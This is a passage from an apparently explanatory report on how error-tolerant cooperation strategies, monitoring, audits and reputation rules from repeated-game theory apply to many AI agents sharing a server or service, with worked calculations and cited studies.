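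*Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition* (Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund, 1997) gives the table for any two strategies of this kind. Each strategy is a list of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each state. Each entry in the table is the product of one agent's probability and the other's. As long as errors keep every probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is exactly one set of long-run shares, regardless of how the agents began.

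### Tit-for-tat

Two tit-for-tat agents therefore each cooperate half the time and earn an average of $(3+0+5+1)/4 = 2.25$ per round. This holds for any error rate strictly between 0 and 1, because the columns of the transition matrix always add up to 1. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.001% doesn't change how often the agents cooperate in the long run.

This is because more reliable agents start fewer disputes but take longer to get out of them. At ε = 1%, a pair at peace lasts about $1/(2\epsilon) = 50$ rounds before somebody slips. The agents then take turns defecting until another slip, which is about 50 rounds away. That slip is equally likely to restore peace or to turn the alternation into mutual defection, and it takes yet another slip to get from there back to alternation. If $A$ is the average number of rounds from the start of the alternation until peace returns, then

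$$A = \frac{1}{2\epsilon} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2\epsilon}+A\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad A = \frac{3}{2\epsilon},$$

or 150 rounds. So the pair has 50 rounds of peace followed by 150 of dispute. At ε = 0.1% the figures are 500 and 1,500, and the share in dispute is still three quarters.

An owner who tests two tit-for-tat agents in ten-round games would miss most of this conflict and probably conclude that they cooperate reliably. Starting from cooperation, each agent cooperates in round $n$ with probability $(1+(1-2\epsilon)^n)/2$. At an error rate of ε = 1%, this probability averages 95% over the first ten rounds but falls to 75% by round 34 and 57% by round 100.

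### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat cooperates after cooperation and forgives a defection with probability $g$. Boerlijst and colleagues use $g = 1/3$, so the agent retaliates against two in three defections on average.

One slip now leads to retaliation with probability 2/3, the partner answers that with probability 2/3, and so on. The expected number of defections per slip, including the slip itself, is

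$$1 + \tfrac{2}{3} + \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 + \dots = 3.$$

To find the cooperation rate $c$, note that an agent cooperates with probability $1-\epsilon$ after its partner cooperates, and with probability $\tfrac{1}{3}(1-\epsilon)+\tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon = (1+\epsilon)/3$ after its partner defects. In the long run both agents cooperate equally often, so

$$c = c(1-\epsilon) + (1-c)\frac{1+\epsilon}{3} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \frac{1+\epsilon}{1+4\epsilon}.$$

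This cooperation rate is 97% at ε = 1% and 79% at ε = 10%. Generous tit-for-tat agents benefit from becoming more reliable, unlike ordinary tit-for-tat agents.

More forgiveness would shorten disputes further, since there are about $1/g$ defections per slip. But a partner can exploit an agent that forgives too easily. Suppose the partner defects once and then cooperates. It gets 5 instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 2. In the next round it gets 3 if the generous agent forgives and 0 otherwise, so it loses $3(1-g)$ on average compared with having cooperated throughout. For very patient agents, defection doesn't pay if

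$$3(1-g) \ge 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g \le \frac{1}{3}.$$

A partner that always defects is easier to deter than one that defects occasionally, so the occasional defector sets the upper limit on $g$. A partner that always defects earns $5g + (1-g) = 1+4g$ per round, which is no more than 3 as long as $g$ is at most 1/2.

If agents discount the future, the limit becomes $g \le 1 - 2/(3\delta)$, which is about 26% at δ = 0.9 and zero at δ = 2/3, where only ordinary tit-for-tat is strict enough. Errors also lower the limit slightly, to about 32.5% at ε = 1% for very patient agents. An owner who isn't sure of δ should probably forgive somewhat less than a third of the time and accept longer disputes. At $g = 10\%$ and ε = 1%, agents still cooperate 91.5% of the time.

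Generosity doesn't fix the incentive problem that makes tit-for-tat fail the test for rare errors. If $g$ is below the limit, an agent whose partner has just defected by mistake still does better by cooperating than by retaliating, so agents that never retaliate can spread among generous ones and leave the population vulnerable to defectors.

The best level of forgiveness also depends on which agents interact with each other. The philosopher Patrick Grim credits Nowak and Sigmund with showing in 1992 that generous tit-for-tat, not tit-for-tat, wins out in a population with random errors. Gevers reports in *Effects of Noise on Cooperation in Harsh Environments* that in Grim's own simulations, where agents dealt only with their neighbours on a grid, the most successful version forgave 60% of defections. With the payoffs used here, a permanent defector would earn 3.4 per round against an agent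 that forgave this often, more than the 3 available from cooperating.

### Win-stay, lose-shift

Win-stay, lose-shift agents cooperate only if both chose the same action in the previous round, so if one of them slips, the states run CC, DC, DD, CC. Both cooperate again two rounds after the slip, and the accident produces three defections in total, the same number as with generous tit-for-tat.

The cooperation rates are therefore almost identical when errors are rare. At ε = 1%, each is 97.1%. Win-stay, lose-shift agents earn slightly less per round (2.95 against 2.97) because two of their three defections fall in the same round, when each agent gets only 1.

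The weakness, as explained earlier, is that win-stay, lose-shift doesn't deter deliberate defection with the payoffs used here. Boerlijst and colleagues show that when errors are rare, it is stable only if

$$T + \delta P < R + \delta R,$$

where $T$ is the payoff from defecting against a cooperator, $R$ the payoff from mutual cooperation and $P$ the payoff from mutual defection. In this game the two sides are equal at δ = 1, so the payoffs lie exactly on the boundary. If $T$ were 4.9, agents with δ above 0.95 would have a reason to cooperate, and if it were 5.1 even infinitely patient agents wouldn't. Nobody knows the payoffs of a real shared server that precisely, so an owner shouldn't rely on win-stay, lose-shift unless the gain from defecting is clearly smaller than the loss from one round of mutual defection.

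Boerlijst and colleagues propose a variant, "Prudent Pavlov", that adds the second round of punishment that makes deterrence possible. The extra round raises defections per slip to five, which lowers cooperation at ε = 1% to about 95%.

All of this assumes that the agents move at the same time. *Optimality Under Noise* (Neill, 2001) examines what happens when they take turns. One slip then locks two win-stay, lose-shift agents into a six-move cycle in which each cooperates only once in three turns. Two tit-for-tat agents fall into mutual defection. A strategy called firm but fair, which cooperates except after its partner has exploited it, recovers quickly when the agents alternate but not when they move together. A rule that restores cooperation between agents that hand work back and forth may therefore be wrong for agents that submit jobs at the same time.

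### Contrition and misread actions

Generous tit-for-tat recovers by chance, while contrite tit-for-tat, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, recovers by keeping track of who was at fault. Each agent is in either good or bad standing. Cooperating puts an agent in good standing, and defecting puts it in bad standing unless it was in good standing and its partner wasn't. An agent using this strategy defects only when it is in good standing and its partner is not.

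If agent A defects by accident, it loses its good standing. In the next round A cooperates and B defects, which B may do without losing its own standing. Accepting this punishment restores A's good standing, and both agents go back to cooperating. The accident produces two defections in total, one by each agent. Solving the Markov chain for the standings gives a cooperation rate of exactly $1/(1+2\epsilon)$.

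| Cooperation rate of two agents with the same strategy | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% | ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 99.7% | 97.1% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
| **Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3)** | 99.7% | 97.1% | 87.5% | 78.6% |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 99.8% | 98.0% | 90.9% | 83.3% |
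| **Always cooperate** | 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 90.0% |

(These are long-run rates. Under grim trigger, the only cooperation left in the long run is accidental.)

Contrite tit-for-tat also gives agents an incentive to follow it. An agent that defects deliberately gains 2 but then gets 0 instead of 3 in the next round, so with these payoffs it has no reason to defect if δ is at least 2/3. The wronged agent benefits from retaliating, since it gets 5 and its partner goes back to cooperating anyway. Boerlijst and colleagues confirm that the strategy is evolutionarily stable when agents sometimes carry out the wrong action.

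Suppose A cooperates, but a perception error makes B read this as a defection. B treats A as being in bad standing and retaliates. Since A cooperated, it treats B's retaliation as an unprovoked defection and retaliates in turn. B treats the matter as settled by its first retaliation, so it counts A's defection as unprovoked too. The two then take turns exploiting each other, as tit-for-tat agents do, because each treats the other's defections as unprovoked.

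If nobody misreads anything else, the feud ends only when the agent whose turn it is to retaliate cooperates by mistake, which happens with probability ε per round. At ε = 1%, that takes 100 rounds on average. If each agent also misreads its partner's cooperation in 0.1% of rounds, a new feud starts after about 500 rounds of peace, and the pair spends roughly a sixth of its time feuding. Misreadings therefore do far more damage here than slips, even though slips are ten times as common, and reducing the slips would make the feuds even longer.

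Win-stay, lose-shift handles misreadings well. After B misreads A's cooperation, B defects alone for one round, both defect in the next, and both then cooperate. Generous tit-for-tat also recovers from misreadings, because it can do so without the agents agreeing about what happened. Prudent Pavlov repairs both kinds of error too. The choice between contrition and generosity therefore depends largely on how reliably the agents see each other's actions. Contrition is better when there is a log that every agent can read and none misreads, but generosity looks safer when agents have to infer overuse from slow response times.

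### Partners that follow different rules

Every rate in the table is for two agents that follow the same strategy. In a multipolar deployment, owners choose their agents' strategies separately, and two strategies that each recover well from errors when paired with a copy of themselves may not recover well when paired with each other.

When a contrite agent plays a win-stay, lose-shift agent, a single slip by the win-stay, lose-shift agent can start a repeating cycle. Both defect in the next round, the contrite agent because it was wronged and its partner because their actions differed. The partner then cooperates because their actions matched, while the contrite agent is still retaliating. That cooperation ends the retaliation, so the contrite agent cooperates in the following round, but its partner defects because their actions differed again. This is the same pair of actions as in the original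 slip, so the cycle repeats, with each agent cooperating in one round out of three.

Boerlijst and colleagues calculate that, when slips are rare, such a pair cooperates mutually in only a third of all rounds. With the payoffs used here, each agent earns an average of 2.33, barely more than each earns when two tit-for-tat agents play each other. As with tit-for-tat, making the slips rarer doesn't help. Agreeing on one repair rule seems more useful than having each owner look for the best one. Testing an agent against copies of itself can't show whether it can restore cooperation with other owners' agents.

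### From one pair to a hundred agents

Suppose 100 agents share a service and every pair interacts once a day. That makes 4,950 pairs and 9,900 decisions a day. With ε = 0.1%, about 10 of those decisions are slips, whatever strategy the agents follow, at least while they are all trying to cooperate.

The number of disputes in progress differs. If new disputes start at a steady rate, this number is that rate times their average length. Among generous agents, two thirds of slips lead to retaliation, which gives 6.6 new disputes a day. Each lasts 3 rounds, so about 20 pairs are in dispute on a typical day.

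| Strategy | Length of a dispute | Pairs in dispute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| **Grim trigger** | permanent | about 2,570 |
| **Tit-for-tat** | 1,500 days | about 2,230 |
| **Generous tit-for-tat (g = 1/3)** | 3 days | about 20 |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 1 day | about 10 |
| **Contrite tit-for-tat** | 1 day | about 10 |

Under grim trigger, a pair gets through a day without a slip with probability $0.999^2$. Half the pairs have broken down when $0.999^{2t} = 1/2$, at about $t = 347$ days. Tit-for-tat looks nearly as bad after one year, but its disputes are milder. Most are still alternations, with an average payoff of 2.5 per round, while a broken grim-trigger pair gets about 1.

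Each day in this example stands for one round, so if the same pairs met once a minute, half of the grim-trigger pairs would be in permanent conflict in less than six hours.

Some disputes also last much longer than average. A slip between two generous agents leads to at least ten retaliations with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%. With 10 slips a day, a dispute that long occurs about once a week. An owner who hears only about the worst cases could easily conclude that the strategy had failed, even though 99.7% of actions were cooperative.

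### Conflicts that nobody can undo

The formula doesn't work if a dispute can end in something permanent, for example if an agent deletes its partner's data or gets another owner's account closed. Averaging such events into $L$ would be misleading because even one may be more than the owners can accept. The probability that at least one happens is a more sensible measure. If each of $m$ independent slips leads to an irreversible outcome with probability $p$, that probability is $1-(1-p)^m$, the same formula as for errors over many steps.

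The 100 agents above slip about 3,600 times a year. If one slip in 10,000 ends irreversibly, the chance of at least one such outcome is about 30% in the first year and 84% within five years. To keep the risk below 1% a year, fewer than about one slip in 360,000 can end irreversibly. Since $m$ clean trials support an upper bound of about $3/m$, an analyst would need to simulate more than a million slips without an irreversible outcome to show that the rate is that low. Hardly anyone will do that, so it is probably better to take the irreversible actions away from the agents, or to require a person's approval for them.

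The response strategy still matters here because every retaliation is another chance for something to go badly wrong. If any defection can cause the danger, $m$ should count all of them. At ε = 0.1%, the 100 agents defect about 20 times a day if they are contrite, about 30 times if they are generous, and eventually 4,950 times if they play tit-for-tat.

### Tournaments with errors

These calculations cover pairs of known strategies. Tournaments test each strategy against many different ones, which is closer to what a deployed agent faces. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the two best-known tournaments around 1980. Tit-for-tat won both, but neither included accidental moves.

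In *When in Doubt*, Bendor, Kramer and Stout (1991) ran a computer tournament with noise to look for strategies that could cope with it. Tit-for-tat did rather poorly. The strategies that did well were generally generous, meaning they cooperated more than their partners did.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared generosity, contrition and win-stay, lose-shift, using tournaments, simulated populations and theoretical analysis. They found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even better against players that had, because it restored cooperation quickly without the risk of exploitation. They judged win-stay, lose-shift "not robust". One likely reason is that it tries cooperating every second round against permanent defectors and so averages a payoff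 of 0.5, while tit-for-tat gets 1 per round after the first. They studied errors in carrying out a choice, so they didn't test contrition where it is weakest.

Researchers can now rerun Axelrod's second tournament with errors, because Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the original Fortran code of all 63 entries working again in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod’s second tournament*. They repeated the whole tournament 25,000 times, using the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and matches of 63 to 308 rounds. Without errors, tit-for-tat came first overall and won 63% of the repetitions.

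They then reversed each intended action with probability 1%. Average cooperation fell from 75% to 65%, and tit-for-tat dropped from 1st place to 28th. The new winner had come 47th in Axelrod's tournament. Otto Borufsen's entry, which works much like tit-for-tat but can break out of alternating retaliation and mutual defection, finished 10th.

This drop is steep for such a low error rate, but it fits the Markov chain. At ε = 1%, cooperation between two tit-for-tat agents falls to 75% after 34 rounds, and even the shortest match was nearly twice that long.

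The results contradict the earlier tournament in one respect. Among Axelrod's entries, the strategies that did better under noise tended to cooperate less than their partners. The winner cooperated 61% of the time, compared with 70% for tit-for-tat. The difference may come from which strategies competed in each tournament. Axelrod's entrants wrote their programs for a game without errors, and Knight and colleagues point out that many would probably have added some forgiveness had they known there would be errors. Cooperating after an accident often leads to exploitation when the partner doesn't repair disputes.

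The effect of errors on tit-for-tat's rank also depends on which strategies it plays against. When Knight and colleagues added 209 newer strategies, tit-for-tat ranked 57th of 272 without errors and 70th with 1% noise, a much smaller drop. Its original victory owed a lot to a field full of cooperative programs, many of them designed to get along with it. Rank also measures payoff against a particular field, so a strategy can rank highly by exploiting weak opponents even if it is often in conflict. Cooperation rates are therefore more useful than ranks for estimating how often conflict happens.

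### What people do when they know about errors

In the incentives experiment described earlier, Fudenberg and colleagues also measured how the 384 participants responded when a partner defected, perhaps by mistake. Leniency was the share of players who kept cooperating right after their partner's first defection, and forgiveness was the share who returned to cooperation after they had started to punish. These measures are close to the quantities in the conflict formula. The chance of retaliation is one minus leniency, and a dispute should last about one divided by forgiveness.

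| Benefit four times the cost | No errors | ε = 1/16 | ε = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leniency** | 42% | 77% | 66% |
| **Forgiveness** | 19% | 47% | 32% |

People retaliated much less when they knew that errors happened. In a questionnaire after the experiment, many said they had attributed a partner's first defection to error.

With these figures, the formula gives a rough estimate that a pair spends about 20% of the time in accidental conflict at ε = 1/8, where one or both players make an error in 23% of rounds, partners retaliate 34% of the time, and a dispute lasts about 3.1 rounds. At ε = 1/16, the estimate is about 6%. Halving the error rate cuts conflict by more than two thirds because people also seem to retaliate less and forgive sooner. Both changes are uncertain, since the difference in leniency between the two error rates was only marginally significant and the difference in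 forgiveness wasn't significant. The estimate also leaves out people who never meant to cooperate, and about 23% of players seemed to be permanent defectors at ε = 1/8.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies the players were using. Without errors, most players at this payoff ratio followed strategies that punish a first defection immediately. With errors, lenient strategies were the most common, especially tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, and tit-for-three-tats, which waits for three. At an error rate of 1/8, they found no sign that anyone played win-stay, lose-shift, even at the payoff ratio where it was an equilibrium. Avoiding it was sensible, because win-stay, lose-shift would have earned 25.4 points per game against the actual mix of players, compared with 29.7 for tit-for-two-tats and 21.0 for always defecting.

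Two agents playing tit-for-two-tats would rarely fall into conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here. At ε = 1%, a dispute starts only when one of them defects by mistake twice in a row, which happens about once in 5,000 rounds. But a partner that defects every other round never triggers retaliation and earns an average of 4 per round. Nobody in the experiment seems to have exploited this weakness much, and at a ratio of 4 they would have gained very little by doing so. An AI agent that searches for the best reply to its partner's strategy is more likely to find the weakness.

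A lenient version of grim trigger defects permanently only after two consecutive rounds that each contain a defection. Without errors it isn't an equilibrium, because a player can defect once without being punished. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that, at a ratio of 4, it becomes an equilibrium when the error rate is between about 3.3% and 27.8%. Errors are then common enough that a player who defects once runs a real risk that an error in the next round will end cooperation permanently.

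## Larger groups, shared errors and uncertain blame

A shared server may have a hundred users, and a slip by one can affect all the rest. The calculations for pairs don't carry over directly, because more agents make more slips and it is harder to tell who slipped.

### When one slip ends cooperation for everyone

Suppose $n$ agents follow a group version of grim trigger, so that any defection ends cooperation for good. Cooperation survives a round only if nobody slips, which has probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. The first slip therefore comes, on average, in round

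$$\frac{1}{1-(1-\epsilon)^n}.$$

| Number of agents | ε = 0.1% | ε = 1% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| **10** | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |
| **100** | 10.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

When slips are rare, the chance of at least one slip is about $n\epsilon$. A group ten times as large therefore needs agents that slip about a tenth as often to cooperate for as long.

Group size matters in the stag hunt too, if the hunt needs everyone. An agent that joins gets 5 if all the others join and 0 otherwise, while playing safe still pays 4. Joining pays only if

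$$(1-\epsilon)^{n-1} \ge \frac{4}{5} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \le 1+\frac{\ln(4/5)}{\ln(1-\epsilon)}.$$

The limit is 224 agents at ε = 0.1%, 23 at ε = 1% and 5 at ε = 5%. If the hunt still succeeds with one agent missing, the limit at ε = 1% rises to 83.

Tolerance is harder to justify when agents are tempted to free-ride. In *Behavioral Mistakes Support Cooperation in an N-Person Repeated Public Goods Game*, Choi and Huhh (2021) study a game in which each agent can contribute to a pool that everyone shares equally. Their agents keep contributing as long as enough others contributed last round. Choi and Huhh show that this tolerance, like the lenient grim trigger described earlier, lets in free-riders if agents never err but can be evolutionarily stable if they sometimes err, because a free-rider uses up part of the group's tolerance.

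To see how much tolerance a group can afford, let each contribution cost 1 and produce 2 for the pool, and let only agents that mean to contribute make errors. Everyone sees the number of defections, and cooperation ends permanently when more than $t$ agents defect in one round. A planned defection makes a difference only if exactly $t$ of the other agents slip, which has probability $P_t$. If $q$ is the probability that at most $t$ of all $n$ agents slip, defecting doesn't pay when

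$$\frac{\delta(1-\epsilon)P_t}{1-\delta q} \ge 1-\frac{2}{n}.$$

For 100 agents with ε = 1% and δ = 0.99, this gives the following results.

| Defections tolerated per round | Average rounds until cooperation ends | Does a planned defection pay? |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.6 | yes |
| **1** | 3.8 | no |
| **2** | 13 | no |
| **3** | 54 | no |
| **4** | 291 | no |
| **5** | 1,870 | yes |

A tolerance of four is the best of these options, although a stricter rule might seem safer. With no tolerance, cooperation is so short-lived that agents have little to lose by defecting. With a tolerance of five, a single defection hardly ever matters.

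### Punishing without knowing who did it

In that example, everyone could count the defections. But agents on a server may know only that it was slow, which could be because someone exceeded a quota or because outside traffic was heavy.

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) analysed the same problem for a cartel. The firms agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm sees its own output and the market price but not what the others produce, and the price also moves with random demand. So the firms set a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all produce as they would without an agreement for a fixed number of periods, then restrict output again.

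In this equilibrium, no firm ever cheats. Every firm can work out that the others have complied and that a low price must have come from weak demand, yet they all still punish it by raising output. Each firm does best to raise its output when the others raise theirs, and if low prices had no consequences, each would gain by overproducing. This could be a problem for AI agents that judge each case on its merits. They would correctly conclude every time that nobody had cheated, and if they then called off the punishment, nothing would deter cheating.

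Here is how the costs work out on the server, using the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. Suppose the server is slow in 5% of rounds even when everyone complies, and each slow round triggers four rounds of mutual defection. Cooperation lasts $1/0.05 = 20$ rounds on average, so the share of time in punishment is

$$\frac{4}{20+4} = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.67, although no agent has broken the agreement or even slipped.

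The punishment must also be enough to deter overuse. Let $G$ be the value of being in the cooperative phase, over and above permanent defection. With δ = 0.9,

$$G = 2 + \delta\,(0.95 + 0.05\,\delta^4)\,G \quad\Rightarrow\quad G \approx 17.3.$$

If one agent's overuse makes the server slow with probability $d$, it gains 2 now and raises the risk of punishment by $d-0.05$. Overuse doesn't pay if

$$(d-0.05)(\delta-\delta^5)\,G \ge 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \ge 0.42.$$

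So overuse has to slow the server at least 42% of the time. Two-round punishments would reduce the share of time spent in punishment to one eleventh but require $d$ to be at least 68%. One-round punishments can't deter overuse at all at this δ. Better monitoring therefore lowers the rate of conflict both by reducing false alarms and by allowing shorter punishments.

### When each agent sees something different

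In Green and Porter's model, all firms see the same price, so they start and stop punishing together. Coordination is much harder if each agent has only its own noisy reading.

Suppose two grim-trigger agents always act as they intend, but each misreads the other's cooperation as defection 1% of the time. In the first round, agent A sees a defection. A knows that B meant to cooperate, so A must have misread the action. B has a 99% chance of having read A's action correctly, so it will very probably cooperate next round. Retaliating would start a conflict that would otherwise not happen, so a patient A does better to ignore what it saw. But if both agents reason this way, neither ever punishes, and each can gain by defecting. If both agents saw the same false alarm, A would know that B was about to defect and would have a good reason to do the same.

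Cooperation is still possible in principle. Sugaya (2011), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proved that players who see only private signals can generally sustain any outcome that is better for each of them than the worst the others could force on it, provided they are patient and each can receive enough different signals. The proof doesn't require the players to communicate, but it shows only that suitable strategies exist, not that separately built agents would find the same ones.

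### How much information a large group needs

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study how good monitoring has to be as a group grows. They begin with a group that learns each round only whether everybody cooperated. If nobody makes errors, this signal is enough to sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because each agent's defection always changes it. With errors, a defection changes the signal only if nobody else errs. At ε = 1%, the chance of that is 91% in a group of 10, 37% in a group of 100 and 0.7% in a group of 500.

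Their general result uses channel capacity, $C$, a measure from information theory of the most that one round's signal can reveal about what all $N$ agents did. When agents err independently, the average amount that an agent could gain in a round by deviating from equilibrium play is at most a constant times

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\cdot\frac{C}{N}}.$$

If this quantity is close to zero, agents behave almost as they would in a one-shot game. The limit applies to private signals as well as public ones, so giving agents the same information doesn't remove it.

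What this means for the server depends on the kind of record. Response time and total load are single numbers however many agents there are, so $C$ stays roughly fixed and the expected length of the interaction, $1/(1-\delta)$, has to grow at least in proportion to the group. A log with a separate entry for each agent carries more information as the group grows, so size is no longer an obstacle. (The limit concerns the average agent. If one seller deals with a thousand buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, it is enough to watch the seller.)

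Privacy protection can cause the same problem. *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* (Pai, Roth and Ullman, 2014) shows that equilibrium play must be close to a one-shot equilibrium in every period when signals satisfy differential privacy, which means that one participant's behaviour barely changes the published result. A provider that publishes only privacy-protected usage totals may therefore remove the agents' reason to keep to their shares.

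Sugaya and Wolitzky show that random audits come close to the best possible use of limited information, so the provider doesn't have to watch every agent. Suppose it publishes the exact usage of 5 randomly chosen agents out of 100 each round, and any agent caught overusing gets 1 instead of 3 for the next 25 rounds. At δ = 0.99, that penalty reduces the agent's discounted payoff by about 44. A 5% chance of it is an expected loss of 2.2, slightly more than the gain of 2 from overuse. An agent that overuses by mistake in 1% of rounds gets caught about once in 2,000 rounds and spends about 1.2% of its time under penalty.

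Punishing the whole group is far less effective. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that if everyone's future payoffs must rise and fall together, $1/(1-\delta)$ has to grow almost exponentially with the size of the group to sustain cooperation. In the contribution game above, with ε = 1% and the best choice of tolerance, 100 agents can sustain cooperation if δ is just above 0.90, an expected interaction of about 10 rounds. For 1,000 agents, δ must be at least 0.9997, or about 3,750 rounds. About ten of the 1,000 agents defect by mistake in an ordinary round, so one more defection rarely decides whether the group passes the test. A stricter test would make each agent's choice matter more, but the group would fail it constantly.

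Large human groups seem to rely on individual penalties. Sugaya and Wolitzky's example is the federation of Quebec maple syrup producers, a cartel of more than 7,000 members. The federation monitors each member's sales and can search a rule-breaker's premises, impound syrup and impose fines. Members apparently comply because of these penalties, rather than out of fear that one breach will start a price war.

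### When partners keep changing

Agents on the open internet may rarely meet the same counterparty twice, so they can't rely on personal retaliation. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community can still sustain cooperation even if each member knows only what has happened to it. Everyone starts by cooperating and defects permanently after meeting a defector. Each new defector turns its next partners into defectors, until the defection reaches the agent that started it.

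This threat deters deliberate defection surprisingly well, because the number of defectors roughly doubles each round at first. In a randomly matched group of 100, about half would be defecting six rounds after the first defection and nearly everyone after nine. But an accidental defection spreads just as fast, and at ε = 1% the first one comes within two rounds on average. According to Min's lecture slides, *Repeated Game*, Kandori himself thought that a little noise would make the arrangement collapse.

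Contagion has an incentive problem as well. A patient agent that has just met a defector may prefer to keep cooperating for a while, to slow the spread of defection. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) solved both problems by making the punishment milder. In one version, everyone returns to cooperation when a public random number takes certain values. Ellison set the chance of a restart so that an agent only slightly prefers not to start a wave of defection. Once a wave has begun, there is less cooperation left to protect, so an agent that has met a defector is willing to defect in turn.

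Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies* that restarts make the arrangement robust to small error rates, but only for a group of fixed size. If restarts end each wave after 20 rounds on average, and all of those rounds count as conflict, a group of 100 agents spends about 17% of its time in conflict at ε = 0.01%, 66% at 0.1% and 93% at 1%. The share depends on $N\epsilon$, the expected number of slips per round in the whole community.

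Ellison's repair also assumes that errors are temporary. Wolitzky describes a proof that if each agent instead has a small, fixed chance of being a permanent defector, average payoffs in a large anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma fall almost to the level of mutual defection, however patient the agents are. A large community already contains some permanent defectors, and one more makes almost no difference to how everyone else behaves. A normal agent can therefore defect all the time and pass as another faulty one. An AI agent that misreads its quota page every time would count as a permanent defector, so this result may be more relevant to such agents than Ellison's.

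Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that cooperation can survive such agents only if the community can punish defectors more severely than it punishes everyone else. That requires agents to recognise each other. If each pair meets often enough, agents can maintain a separate relationship with each partner. Otherwise they need to share what they know. Wolitzky's example is gossip, in which partners exchange opinions about every other member's standing, so the information passed on at each meeting grows with the size of the community.

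### Reputation rules that survive errors

A public reputation system serves the same purpose as gossip. In the standard model, one agent at a time can give up $c$ to give another a benefit $b$, and every agent has a public label, good or bad. Under a rule called Simple Standing, an agent gets a bad label only for refusing to help a good agent. Refusing to help a bad agent is justified and doesn't harm the refuser's label, so one mistake doesn't set off a chain of punishments. Stern Judging is stricter and also gives a bad label to anyone who helps a bad agent.

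Earlier work mostly examined these rules with vanishingly rare errors. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, found conditions that hold at any error rate. Let $\mu$ be the chance that the system assigns the wrong label, $\mu_e$ the chance that an agent fails to help when it means to, and $\epsilon_{DC}$ the chance that a refusal looks like help. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are both evolutionarily stable exactly when

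$$\frac{b}{c} > \frac{1}{(1-2\mu)(1-\mu_e)(1-\epsilon_{DC})}.$$

The formula is simple because an agent is the receiver once, on average, before it next gives and earns a new label, since it is equally likely to be the giver or the receiver in its next interaction. Without errors in giving, a good label is therefore worth exactly $b$. Helping a good agent raises the chance of a good label from $\mu$ to $1-\mu$, and this gain is the factor $1-2\mu$ in the formula.

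If all three error rates are 1%, the benefit has to be more than about 1.04 times the cost. This threshold rises to 1.23 times at 5%, 1.54 times at 10% and 2.6 times at 20%. Wrong labels raise it the most, because $\mu$ counts twice. Cooperation is also fairly frequent in the stable state. With $\mu$ and $\mu_e$ both at 1% and no misread refusals, about 98% of agents have a good label and agents help on 97% of occasions.

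Glynatsi and colleagues found that a third rule, Staying, remains stable over the widest range of error rates. Staying leaves an agent's label unchanged after an interaction with a bad agent, so bad labels last longer and agents have more reason to avoid them.

All these results assume that everyone agrees on each agent's label. Two platforms with separate records might label the same agent differently, and then a refusal that is justified on one platform would look like an offence on the other.

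Without an authority to assign labels, agents have to judge partners by their records. Heller and Mohlin (2015), in *Observations on Cooperation*, studied which kinds of record can sustain cooperation. In their model, agents see at least two of a new partner's past interactions and sometimes make mistakes, and a few follow arbitrary strategies. Always defecting is stable whatever the records contain. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation is stable for only one of the four kinds of record they consider.

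| What the record shows about each past interaction | Can cooperation be stable? |
|---|---|
| **The partner's action** | no |
| **Whether anybody defected, but not who** | no |
| **Both agents' actions** | no |
| **Whether the partner was the only one to defect** | yes |

Records that don't assign blame fail because they let conflict spread through the population. As with generous tit-for-tat, deterrence requires a punishment probability of at least 2/3. A conflict marks the victim's record as well as the defector's, so even at this minimum, each conflict leads to an average of $2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$ new ones. If only the lone defector gets a bad mark, each defection leads to an average of 2/3 new defections, and the chain dies out.

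More surprisingly, agents do worse when they can see both actions. When punishment is this severe, normal agents often defect alone to punish somebody, so mutual defection is the stronger sign of a faulty agent. Agents then punish lone defections less than mutual ones, even though lone defections are the ones that need deterring. A platform that publishes full histories may therefore support less cooperation than one that publishes a single well-chosen fact.

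Agents may also manipulate their reputations. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers retaliated against bad ratings by giving buyers bad ratings in return, until 2008, when the company stopped letting sellers leave negative feedback for buyers. An agent with a poor record can also come back under a new name, so no penalty can leave it worse off than a newcomer. One remedy is to make newcomers accept unfavourable terms at first. But when honest agents sometimes get bad ratings by mistake, the ease of changing names limits how much cooperation any rating system can achieve, even among very patient agents.

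### Errors that strike several agents at once

The formulas so far assume that agents err independently, which is doubtful when many of them run on the same model. For two agents, let $X_1$ and $X_2$ equal 1 when the respective agent errs and 0 otherwise. Each has mean ε and variance $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$, so a correlation of $\rho$ means a covariance of $\rho\epsilon(1-\epsilon)$. The probability that both err is the mean of $X_1X_2$, which is the product of the two means plus the covariance:

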